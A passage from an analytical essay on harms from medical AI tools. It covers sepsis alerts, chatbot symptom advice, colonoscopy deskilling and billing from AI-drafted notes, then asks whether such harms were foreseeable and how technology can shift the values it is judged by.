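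Singh explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which differ between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. If a doctor suspected sepsis at noon and ordered antibiotics, the model, which counted antibiotics among its inputs, could raise its score fifteen minutes later. That score would be correct but too late to help, because the doctor had already acted. The Michigan team left out scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

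Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that the threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. The low threshold could partly explain the number of false alarms, but not the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and it did better at every site. So Epic corrected much of the fault, some time after independent researchers had measured it. As of August 2025, 95 organisations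 with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next twelve hours. The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the share of cases caught, because Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, for whom the model gives no reliable score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model would have caught about 42% of the total.

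Such results also depend on how researchers measure them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. The researchers compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with three official definitions of sepsis. One definition counted 5,832 cases and another 2,366, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition Epic had used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common first step when someone suspects sepsis.

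In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model that produces a new score every fifteen minutes, using 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine. Most evaluations take one score per patient, usually the highest, and on that basis the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the scores hour by hour as they arrived, which is closer to what nurses and doctors experience, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for each true one.

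Many hospitals mute alerts for a few hours after each one, as Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the mute then hides a later, useful alert. Tufts was using the general version of the model, without local training, so other hospitals may do better. Still, a hospital that mutes alerts to reduce interruptions for staff should check which ones it hides.

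### Members of the public with a chatbot

The newer cases involve tools familiar to current users. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, could already pass medical licensing examinations. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally used at home, which for most meant an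 internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose correctly about as often as those using one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

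In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only some of the relevant information. When a model did suggest the right condition, the user often did not adopt it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were not good at identifying the correct ones. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

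Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the result. The models sometimes scored above 80% on examination questions about conditions for which their human users scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, it found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it struggled with different scenarios. These differences matter for design because developers who cannot recruit a thousand volunteers will be tempted to simulate them.

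The results do not quite support the claim on Bean and colleagues' website that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with a search or their own judgement. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next, the decision that affects a patient's safety. Part of the gap in naming conditions may also come from how many each side listed, since participants gave only 1.33 on average and more guesses mean more chances to be right. The participants were only imagining an illness, and real pain or fear might change how people use a chatbot, for better or worse.

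The models are also out of date, because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users will do better too. A model that questions people the way a doctor does could close much of the gap, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people to find out.

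### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. The trials compared examinations with and without the tool, so it was still an open question whether regular use changes how doctors work when they don't have it.

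Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the centres used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

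Besides chance, differences between the "before" and "after" periods could explain the result. This was an observational study, and using the AI only on certain dates did not make the two periods alike. The most worrying difference, which Budzyń and colleagues report, is that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from the waiting list. Doctors with fuller lists may withdraw the camera faster and miss more, with or without AI. The researchers had no data on withdrawal times, so they could not rule this out.

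Some other details support a real decline, while others cast doubt on it. The second group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found a decline. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. The fall was also steepest at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

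Even if the AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The 19 doctors had been practising for 27.6 years on average, and it would be odd for them to lose so much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the study cannot show which one occurred.

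After the AI was introduced, the detection rate was 25.3% with it switched on and 22.4% without it, so the tool would look helpful in an ordinary trial. But 25.3% is no better than the 28.4% the same doctors had managed before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues infer that some of the benefit in earlier trials may have come from worse performance in the comparison group. They do not show that this happened, and after they adjust for the patients, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. Their study is a good reason to run the randomised crossover trials they call for, but only weak grounds to stop using the tools, since nobody has yet shown a rise in cancers.

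### Notes and bills

Developers designed note-writing tools, which draft notes from the conversation they pick up, to save time and let doctors look at patients instead of screens. In the United States, the note also supports the bill. A fuller note can justify a higher charge for the same visit, and some insurance plans receive more money for patients with more recorded diagnoses. In 2025, some American health systems reported billing more after adopting the tools, and vendors promote this to hospitals.

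Higher bills are not harmful in themselves. The software may record work that doctors were already doing but were too busy to write down, in which case the earlier bills were too low. Doctors may use the time they save to see more patients. Or the draft may list a condition that came up only in passing, and the doctor signs it without much thought. Insurers and patients pay more in all three cases, but only the third involves a false record.

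A before-and-after figure from one health system cannot distinguish between these explanations. It cannot even show that the software caused the rise, because an organisation that buys such a tool may be changing its billing practices at the same time. A more convincing study would give the tool to randomly chosen doctors, compare the charge per visit as well as the number of visits, and have independent reviewers check a sample of notes against recordings. For now, this case is weaker evidence of harm than the other five. It still belongs with them because a laboratory test of the notes' accuracy would not measure whether the tool saves time or raises revenue, which are separate effects.

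### Faults, misfits and changes in behaviour

These problems fall into three groups that need different repairs. Some are faults in the tool that would cause trouble in any hospital. Others are misfits, where the tool works but the setting lacks something it needs. The rest arise because people change their behavior in response to the tool.

| Case | Fault in the tool | Misfit with the setting | Change in behaviour |
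|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Predicted cost instead of illness | | |
| Thai eye screening | | Rooms too bright, slow internet, distant specialists | |
| Sepsis alarm | First version learned from billing codes and late signs | More alerts than staff can follow up | Staff mute alerts and may miss later ones |
| Chatbots for the public | Inconsistent advice | Users leave out symptoms and cannot pick the right suggestion | |
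| Colonoscopy | | | Possibly fewer adenomas found without AI |
| Note-writing | Possibly overstated notes | Payment rules reward longer notes | Possibly more visits and higher charges |

Only the developer can properly repair a fault, and better versions followed in the first and third cases. Misfits are more open to dispute, because each side can ask the other to adapt. Epic wanted hospitals to tune the model, and a Thai clinic could reasonably have asked Google for a system that works with photographs taken in a room that is not fully dark.

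Whether a problem lies in the tool or in how it is used also depends on what the tool is for. If a chatbot's job is to answer medical questions, a user who forgets to mention a stiff neck has used it badly. If its job is to advise people with no medical training, failing to ask about the neck is a fault in the chatbot. In van de Poel's terms, the second chatbot does not embody the value its makers intended, while the first does, but the user's mistake keeps that value from being realised.

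Changes in behaviour are the hardest to deal with, partly because they can distort the evidence. In the Polish centres, the examinations without AI were supposed to show what doctors do unaided, but the AI may have changed how doctors work without it. Wong and colleagues raise a similar worry about the sepsis model, because their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, a false alarm can become a recorded case of sepsis, making the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, but their hospitals had already been using the old one. Note-writing tools could have a similar effect on a larger scale, because if they change which diagnoses doctors record, they also change the data developers will use to build the next risk score.

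## Could better foresight have caught these harms?

It is much easier to explain a harm afterwards than to predict it. Most of the harms in the six clinical cases look obvious now. A program that predicts cost will favour people who already receive expensive care, and a clinic with long queues and no dark room will produce some bad photographs. Whether the cases are an argument for better design depends on whether the developers could reasonably have named these harms before release. If nobody could have, more careful design would have changed little.

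### What forecasts leave out

In *Technologies of Humility*, Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, calls forecasting methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris". She argues that they concentrate on known risks, but their technical sophistication gives the false impression that they have covered everything. They also hide value judgements in expert language, which makes it harder for people who don't use that language to object.

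She also complains that experts rarely revise their starting assumptions. Toxicologists kept refining their tests of single chemicals, although people are exposed to many at once. After a gas leak at a US-designed chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry improved its accounting and risk communication but did not develop a way to assess the risks of moving such a plant into a very different industrial culture. Refining the care-management program's cost forecasts would have been the same kind of mistake.

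Van de Poel summarises Jasanoff as saying that predictive methods deny uncertainty and ignorance. Jasanoff's own phrase, "peripheral blindness", is a little milder, and she wants to supplement prediction rather than abolish it. Under her "technologies of humility", people would ask what a project is for, whom it will hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know. They can ask these questions before release, so her critique applies to narrow forecasting more than to foresight in general.

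### Knowledge that nobody puts together

Sometimes a company already has the knowledge it needs, but that knowledge is spread among different people. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can run an economy well, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people. In a market, prices bring some of it together. If wheat runs short, bread costs more, and shoppers buy less of it without having to know why. Gogoll points out that software companies have no equivalent of prices to bring ethical knowledge together. Nothing gets more expensive when an engineer makes a choice that will harm someone, at least until the harm has happened.

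An engineer who holds part of the relevant knowledge may also not see its ethical importance, because engineers learn to treat such things as technical matters. If that engineer does speak up, colleagues may discount the warning because they see ethics as outside an engineer's job.

Gogoll imagines an insurance company whose software converts customers' addresses into data about their neighbourhoods, a step called geocoding. A data engineer knows these data improve predictions and closely track race and income. The actuaries know the company will use the resulting score to price health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race and that the law on stand-ins for race is unclear. The marketing department knows the company advertises its fairness. No one person knows all of this, and the engineer thinks of geocoding as a routine way to enrich the data.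 If the engineer does object, a manager may ask for a statistical analysis, or refer the matter to the lawyers, who do not understand the step and advise everyone to proceed with caution.

This is a good criticism of value-sensitive design as companies often practise it. A team can start from fairness, derive requirements from it and never hear about the geocoding. Bringing everyone into one workshop may not help either if the engineer does not think the geocoding step is worth mentioning.

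Gogoll also illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a decision has ten ethically relevant aspects. Somebody in the company could notice six of them, staff recognise three, and one influences the decision, so the company has failed to act on 90% of them. This example suggests that removing one obstacle helps even if the others remain, although Gogoll concludes that it achieves nothing. If managers took every recognised concern seriously, three aspects would influence the decision and the gap would shrink to 70%, so a company that can manage only one reform should still make it.

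The argument explains why companies fail to foresee harms, but it doesn't show that the harms are unforeseeable. In the insurance example, the company had all the relevant facts before it sold any policies.

### A study of operating-room scheduling

Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025), in *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, saw something similar at a Canadian hospital that was developing an AI system with a local company. The system was meant to reduce wasted operating-room time by predicting how long each operation would take, warning of likely overruns and applying rules about which patients should go first. The researchers attended 23 design and coordination meetings, followed the scheduling clerks for 82 hours over 22 sessions, held 56 interviews and read 478 pages of design documents.

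In the design meetings, it was mostly surgeons and the project's sponsors who described scheduling, and they presented it as following rules the surgeons had already set. "They just fill the slots," one surgeon said of the clerks. According to Bhardwaj and Faraj, the clerks and nurses took no part in developing the system. The designers built it around surgeons' priority categories, past operating times and the order of the waiting list. They treated a patient's anxiety, readiness or disrupted home life as noise.

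The clerks did much more than fill slots. Before booking a patient, they checked the notes for signs that the person was not ready for surgery. They knew which surgeons overbooked and which finished early. When rebooking cancelled operations, they considered who had travelled a long way or arranged childcare. They rearranged the day around emergencies, broken equipment and the availability of anaesthetists.

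Some of this conflicted with the design. The hospital is a trauma centre, so emergencies often displace planned operations. The system was supposed to favour patients who had already lost a slot, but it counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. A clerk recalled a patient who had chartered a plane to get there, lost the slot and received no priority because the rule did not cover the case. Administrators wanted to rank patients by waiting time, while a nurse manager asked whether someone who had waited almost a year should go ahead of someone with cancer. The clerks had been quietly settling such conflicts, so few people had noticed them until the designers needed a rule.

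The training data had problems too. The system was to learn operating times from codes that surgeons had entered for other purposes. Some surgeons chose the code for a shorter operation because it got them the equipment they wanted. One surgeon always entered two and a half hours for operations that took at least three and a half. Specialties also differed on whether to include preparation and anaesthesia in the total.

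Bhardwaj and Faraj call the result *epistemic foreclosure*, meaning that early choices about what a system represents rule out moral and practical considerations before anyone properly weighs them. The database has no field for recording a clerk's concern for a patient who has come by plane, so no later improvement to the algorithm will take that concern into account.

The study covers one hospital and a system still in development, so it cannot show that patients ended up worse off. Its account of the clerks may also be too favourable. The discretion that lets a clerk help the patient with the chartered plane also lets a clerk favour whoever telephones most often, so the surgeons had reason to want consistency. Bhardwaj and Faraj say the interplay between staff keeps scheduling fair, but they give no figures on who got operations sooner.

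The researchers present the study as a warning about design, but it is also fairly good evidence that foresight can work. They found the omissions during development, in about 145 hours of observation and interviews. The designers could have found many of them by sitting with the clerks for a week.

### Effects that come from combinations

A more serious challenge to foresight is that some effects arise from interactions between the parts of a system and are difficult or impossible to predict from the parts alone. Philosophers and scientists call such effects *emergent*. *Algorithmic emergence* (2025) applies this idea to British health care. Developers build AI for the areas of medicine that produce suitable data. Health services then invest in the infrastructure those areas need, which makes the areas more attractive to developers. Medicine's priorities could shift in this way without anyone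 deciding that they should.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give a smaller example. An employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A service from another firm classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a suitable reply. The company ends up with a formal report about someone who was briefly stressed. Each component may have worked as its makers intended, and each firm typically sees and controls only its own component.

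But an effect that nobody can deduce from the parts may still be foreseeable in other ways. Nobody could tell from the sepsis model's code that staff would mute its alerts, but a nurse who had worked with noisy monitors might well have guessed it. Neumann and Singh themselves want auditors to examine how the components work together, and auditors can do part of this before release if the firms give them access. The argument from emergence is most convincing where the interactions involve many institutions over several years, because nobody can test those in advance. The shift in medical priorities would be one case, and the effect of note-writing tools on the price of care may be another.

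### Worrying about the wrong future

People who try to anticipate harms may still focus on the wrong ones. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises a habit in debates about nanotechnology of treating remote possibilities as present problems. For example, a writer first suggests that brains could be connected directly to machines, then concludes that machines will read people's thoughts and that society must therefore protect mental privacy now. He argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that directing it at incredible futures leaves less for technologies that are already changing the world.

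The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* discusses a similar complaint about AI, that ethicists who take companies' promises seriously may make marketing hype more believable, and that some of them overcompensate with apocalyptic forecasts.

Some preparation for an unlikely outcome makes sense if the outcome would be bad enough, which is why people insure their houses against fire. But this principle does little to help with the six clinical cases, where the problems involved things like billing codes, room lighting and slow internet. Finding those problems in advance would have taken local knowledge more than imagination.

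In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann later distinguished between preparing for things that can happen in the world as we know it and imagining a future world that new technology has transformed. Learner drivers who see a ball roll into the road expect a child to follow, and pilots practise for engine failure in a storm, because similar things have happened before. Imagining a transformed world is much more doubtful, he argues, and can distract people from what is in front of them. He gives the example of fracking, an old idea that took policymakers by surprise while they were watching for scientific breakthroughs.

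### Preparing without predicting

Defenders of anticipation reply that Nordmann understands it too narrowly. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, distinguishes four approaches to the future, most of which do not depend on predicting it. In the approach Urueña values most, a wide range of people examine whether proposed futures are plausible and desirable. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, David Guston describes anticipation as an ability that a whole society can build to manage new technologies while it still can. This ability combines foresight with involving the public and bringing the results into the research itself.

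Some defenders still rely on forecasts. Brey (2012) argues in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* that only methodologically sound forecasting and futures studies can overcome the problem of uncertainty. If so, his approach is only as good as the forecasts, and Jasanoff's criticisms apply to it directly.

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) applies the less predictive approach to medicine. It sorts risks by when they are likely to matter, from those of tools already in clinics to those of systems that may one day manage care with little human involvement. A hospital or regulator then prepares for several scenarios by testing its rules against each one and examining the assumptions and incentives that determine which risks people notice. Yang and colleagues describe the framework as a way of organising analysis and say that nobody has yet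 validated it as an assessment tool.

A colonoscopy unit could do something like this on a small scale. Before buying the AI, its doctors might agree that their unaided performance could get worse, improve or stay the same, without needing to know which. They could start recording unaided detection rates straight away, along with the withdrawal times that the Polish study lacked, and decide how large a fall in detection would make them act. The drawback is that each extra scenario gives busy people something else to record.

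### How to tell whether a harm was foreseeable

Some practitioners also believe in starting early. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine people who build, manage or regulate AI systems, and concluded that developing AI responsibly depends partly on embedding ethics early in design. The interviews also revealed organisations that put speed ahead of ethical reflection. This suggests that Gogoll, who stresses the structure of knowledge, gives too little weight to incentives. But nine interviews cannot show that earlier ethical work would have caught any particular harm. The practitioners may also have been speaking with hindsight, since by 2025 they could read how the famous cases of bias had turned out.

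Once people know that an event has happened, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Anyone who reads that the care-management program predicted cost already knows what to look for, but its developers had many other choices to worry about, most of which never made the news.

Better evidence would date from before the harm. A published warning or an internal memo would count if it was specific enough to act on. So would an earlier case of a similar tool causing similar trouble. Researchers can also take a check that the developers could feasibly have run at the time, apply it to the old data and see whether it reveals the problem.

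A stricter test would be to describe a tool to experts who do not know what happened and ask them to list its likely harms. The researchers would have to count the wrong guesses too, because foresight can raise false alarms. If a panel lists fifty possible harms, including all four that later occur, it has missed nothing but has also given the company 46 false alarms to investigate. Companies could help by recording their own forecasts before release so that others can score them later. Until someone runs such a test, any verdict on past cases is partly a matter of judgement and will probably overstate how much was foreseeable.

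### Sorting the six cases

With that warning, most of the harms fall into two groups. Developers could have found and prevented some at the design stage. For the others, people could have predicted the kind of harm but not its size without seeing people use the tool. A third group would be harms that nobody could reasonably have predicted.

| Harm | Foreseeable? | What someone could have done before wide use |
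|---|---|---|
| Care program underrates Black patients' needs | Yes, and preventable at design | Compare scores with recorded illness, by race |
| First sepsis model relies on signs that treatment has begun | Yes, and preventable at design | Leave out scores from after a clinician acted |
| Staff mute sepsis alerts and may miss later ones | In kind, not in size | Count alerts on old records, then observe one ward |
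| Eye-screening system rejects many photographs | In kind, not in size | Try it on every patient at one clinic |
| Chatbot users leave out symptoms and overlook good suggestions | In kind, not in size | Run an experiment with volunteers |
| Doctors possibly find fewer adenomas without AI | In kind, not in size | Start recording unaided performance |
| Note-writing tools possibly raise bills without more care | In kind, not in size | Read the payment rules, then compare doctors with and without the tool |

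The care-management program is the clearest failure of design. Researchers had documented unequal access to care in the United States long before 2019, and the comparison that exposed the bias used ordinary patient records. Gogoll treats fairness as a concern that machine learning raises whatever the product is for, so engineers can learn during their training to check for it. Yet Yang and colleagues report that oversight frameworks still rarely include working standards for auditing stand-ins such as cost.

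The eye-screening system is a borderline case for foresight. Its laboratory test used only gradable photographs, which suggests that someone knew some photographs could not be graded. A visit to a few clinics would have revealed the bright rooms and slow connections, and perhaps a rough rejection rate. It is harder to learn from an office abroad how much a rejection burdens a patient.

In 2021, the year the Polish centres introduced their colonoscopy tool, Sand and colleagues told doctors to watch for a decline in their own skill, but they did not estimate how large it would be. The chatbot study shows that a harm can sometimes be measured without releasing the product. Any doctor could have predicted that users would leave out symptoms, and an experiment with volunteers was enough to show how much this could matter.

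Whether a tool is worth having often depends on how large its problems are. The eye-screening system rejected one photograph in five, which was too many for the clinics to treat as a nuisance. They could have done so if it had rejected one in a hundred. Foresight was therefore more useful for deciding what developers should measure than for deciding what hospitals should buy.

None of the six cases clearly belongs in the third group. Even the finding that muting alerts can hide the useful ones came from a simulation on old hospital records, which someone could have run earlier. Hindsight bias could explain this apparent success for foresight, and so could the way the cases came to light, since researchers usually find harms they have thought to measure. It took scientists decades to connect halogenated hydrocarbons with damage to the ozone layer. If medical AI is causing a kind of harm that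 nobody has yet imagined, it is missing from these cases because nobody has studied it.

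## What if the technology changes the values by which it is judged?

Designers and testers both need a standard to judge a technology by. If a chatbot makes follow-up care less personal, that counts against it only if people think care should be personal. But people can change what they value, or what they think a value requires. This is called value change, and the technology they are judging is sometimes one of its causes.

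### The moral version of the control dilemma

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, extend Collingridge's control dilemma to moral judgement. People who judge a technology early use values that may change before its effects appear. If they wait until the effects are known, the technology may have helped to shape the values they judge it by. Kruizinga, Zwart and Frissen (2025), in *An absurdist ethics of AI*, apply this dilemma to AI and conclude that ethical judgement about it always risks ignorance, bias or both.

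A technology could change the values by which it is judged even if Collingridge's dilemma were solved. Suppose a hospital could forecast every effect of a chatbot that checks on patients after discharge, and could remove it overnight at no cost. Staff and patients would still have to decide whether those effects were good. After five years with the chatbot, they might answer differently than on the first day because their expectations had changed, and removing it would not bring the old expectations back.

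### Privacy and Google Glass

Kudina and Verbeek studied Google Glass, internet-connected glasses with a camera and a small display, introduced in 2013. Google took privacy to mean that wearers controlled their own data. This definition did little to protect the people around them, who could not tell whether they were being filmed.

Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions of Google Glass to see how people were redefining privacy. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) report in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* that people in these discussions connected privacy with the polite inattention strangers show each other in public, with control over how they present themselves, and with the chance to have things forgotten. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) note in *Value Change and Technological Design* that people felt intruded upon at the dinner table even when the glasses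 were not recording, so some of the unease was not about data.

Kudina and Verbeek call their method a "modest" form of anticipation. Researchers listen to people's reactions to a technology while it is familiar enough to provoke them but new enough to change, rather than guessing what people will value in twenty years. In the Glass case, this revealed a gap in Google's idea of privacy that a list of the wearer's rights would not have shown.

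The study cannot show how common these views were, because people who comment online about a gadget don't represent the public. It also cannot easily distinguish a new value from an old one that nobody had needed to put into words, since people disliked being stared at long before 2013. The moral dilemma concerns the stage when a technology is already in wide use, but Google stopped selling Glass to the general public in 2015, so nobody learned whether the objections would have faded by then.

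### Life support and the definition of death

Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, argues that new technologies can unsettle the norms people need for discussing whether those technologies are desirable. On this view, known as techno-moral change, everyday morality is mostly routine. A technology disrupts the routine, people argue about values they had taken for granted, and eventually a new routine forms.

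Before mechanical ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function usually stopped within minutes of each other, so doctors rarely had to ask which one determined whether the person was alive. A ventilator could keep the heart beating after the brain had stopped working. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes how doctors could then preserve organs they would previously have lost, and had to ask whether they might keep a body going for that purpose. Most ethicists came to accept the practice, preferably with prior consent, and medicine adopted brain death as a new understanding of death. An engineer who had given an early ventilator the requirement "keep the patient alive" would have found, some years later, that people no longer agreed on what that meant.

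The design of the machine can matter too. *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction* uses Israeli legislation to argue that medical technology and its regulation strongly influence how people think about end-of-life decisions. Israeli law treats stopping continuous ventilation differently from not starting the next round of an intermittent treatment. Lawmakers therefore provided for ventilators with timers, which would turn one long treatment into a series of short ones.

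Technology can get too much credit for changes in values. In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) points out that personal values in the Netherlands had already begun to shift when the contraceptive pill, the usual example of a device that transformed morality, arrived there around 1963. Condoms had existed for centuries without any comparable effect. *A Modest Art*, on privacy in home care that uses monitoring technology, argues that users do not simply adjust their values to what a device makes possible, because those values are part of their identity and culture. The ventilator is a stronger example than the pill of technology changing values, since the question of brain death would hardly have come up without it.

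### Designing for values that may change

If values can change, a designer who works from today's values may build something that people later find unacceptable. *Design for value change* (van de Poel, 2018) classifies value change and proposes some design responses. Van Der Weij and colleagues, including van de Poel, distinguish five forms of value change. The medical examples in the table are hypothetical.

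| Form of change | Example from Van Der Weij and colleagues | What it might look like in medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in energy technology | Access to a human clinician, which nobody had to ask for when all clinicians were human |
| An existing value becomes relevant | Mental health, once wind turbines proved noisy | Doctors' unaided skill becomes a factor in buying a colonoscopy tool |
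| Priorities change | Car design gives more weight to pedestrians | Patients come to prefer a fast answer to a familiar doctor |
| A value changes its meaning | Privacy shifts from private space to personal data | Privacy comes to cover what software infers about a patient |
| A value gets new requirements | The EU bans battery cages for hens | A regulator wants accuracy figures for more skin tones |

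They recommend three design strategies. An *adaptable* product is one that people can alter, such as an app with settings. A product that is *flexible in use* stays the same but lets people use it in different ways, such as a thermostat they can also adjust by hand. A *value-robust* product still works acceptably if people come to rank or interpret the relevant values differently.

Robustness is the most ambitious of these, and Van Der Weij and colleagues describe it in two ways that can conflict. They say a robust design is "good enough" under different sets of values, but also that designers should choose the option with the best average score across those sets. As an invented example, suppose a hospital is comparing three ways to follow up patients after discharge, each scored out of 10.

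| Design | Today's priorities | Human contact matters more | Privacy matters more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic messages only | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Automatic messages, with a nurse on request | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Nurse calls, all recorded and analysed | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7.7 |

The recorded calls have the best average, but if 5 is the lowest acceptable score, only the second design is good enough in every column. For a product that will be hard to withdraw, judging designs by their lowest score seems safer. Under either rule, someone has to choose which possible futures to include, so robustness depends on anticipation. *Exploring techno-moral change* (Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, 2009) offers a method for this, using recurring patterns of argument about new technologies to imagine future moral controversies, with a hypothetical obesity pill as the test case.

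All three strategies help people adapt a technology to changing values, but none provides a way to judge whether those values are changing for the better. A hospital that can adjust how often its chatbot hands patients over to a nurse can raise the rate when patients demand more contact, but it can just as easily lower the rate once they have stopped asking.

### Could AI lower the standard of good care?

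Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, fears that relying on AI that talks to patients, such as symptom checkers and follow-up chatbots, may gradually change what people mean by good care, from "relational responsiveness" to "procedural adequacy". The paper largely sets aside tools that read scans. A nurse who phones a patient after surgery may notice a hesitation and ask about it, whereas a chatbot asks about pain and fever, compares the answers with its thresholds and sends reassurance. If hospitals come to treat a completed check-in as good follow-up, they will have lowered the standard without anyone having argued for the change.

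Part of this argument depends on Wagner's definition of care, which has three elements: responding to a patient's needs as they arise, attending to the patient as a particular person, and being answerable for how one interprets and meets those needs. Software cannot be answerable in this sense, so it cannot fully replace a caregiver. Wagner accepts AI that assists clinicians who remain answerable, is more doubtful about AI that filters what passes between clinician and patient, and objects most to AI that replaces the clinician's part in the relationship.

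Even under this definition, tasks may differ in how much care they need. A reminder to take antibiotics may need very little. Wagner acknowledges that disability-rights scholars have long associated "care" with paternalism and loss of control. Procedure also has merits, since a patient whom doctors have often brushed off might prefer a system that asks everyone the same questions.

The other part of the argument is a prediction about how standards will change, for which Wagner collected no new data. The existing studies Wagner cites are relevant to a different question:

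- In experiments on touch, people found a human hand more comforting than a robot's. A robot that touched people's shoulders during a stressful video lowered their heart rate but not their reported distress, and up to 36% disliked the touch or would have preferred none.
- In a 2021 experiment, patients whom researchers randomly assigned to a scenario with AI-only care reported less trust and satisfaction than those whose scenario included a doctor.
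- Patients in focus groups wanted a doctor in charge, a way to opt out and a chance to dispute the AI's recommendations.

These studies suggest that many people notice and mind when the human is missing. None followed the same people, or the same hospital, for long enough to see a standard fall. If anything, they show that the standard had not yet fallen among the people studied. Researchers could use them as a baseline and repeat them every few years to find out whether Wagner is right. If hospital contracts or rulings on complaints began to define adequate follow-up by the number of messages sent, that would also support the prediction, even if patients still wanted more.

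### Why testing does not escape the problem

Testing in practice does not necessarily avoid the difficulty. Testers can ask people what they think of the technology after using it, but a satisfied answer reflects people's expectations as well as their treatment. Suppose patients' satisfaction is the attention they receive minus the attention they expect, each out of 10. This year they receive 7 and expect 7, so the hospital scores 0. Five years later they receive 5 but have learned to expect only 4, so the score rises to 1 even though patients get less attention.

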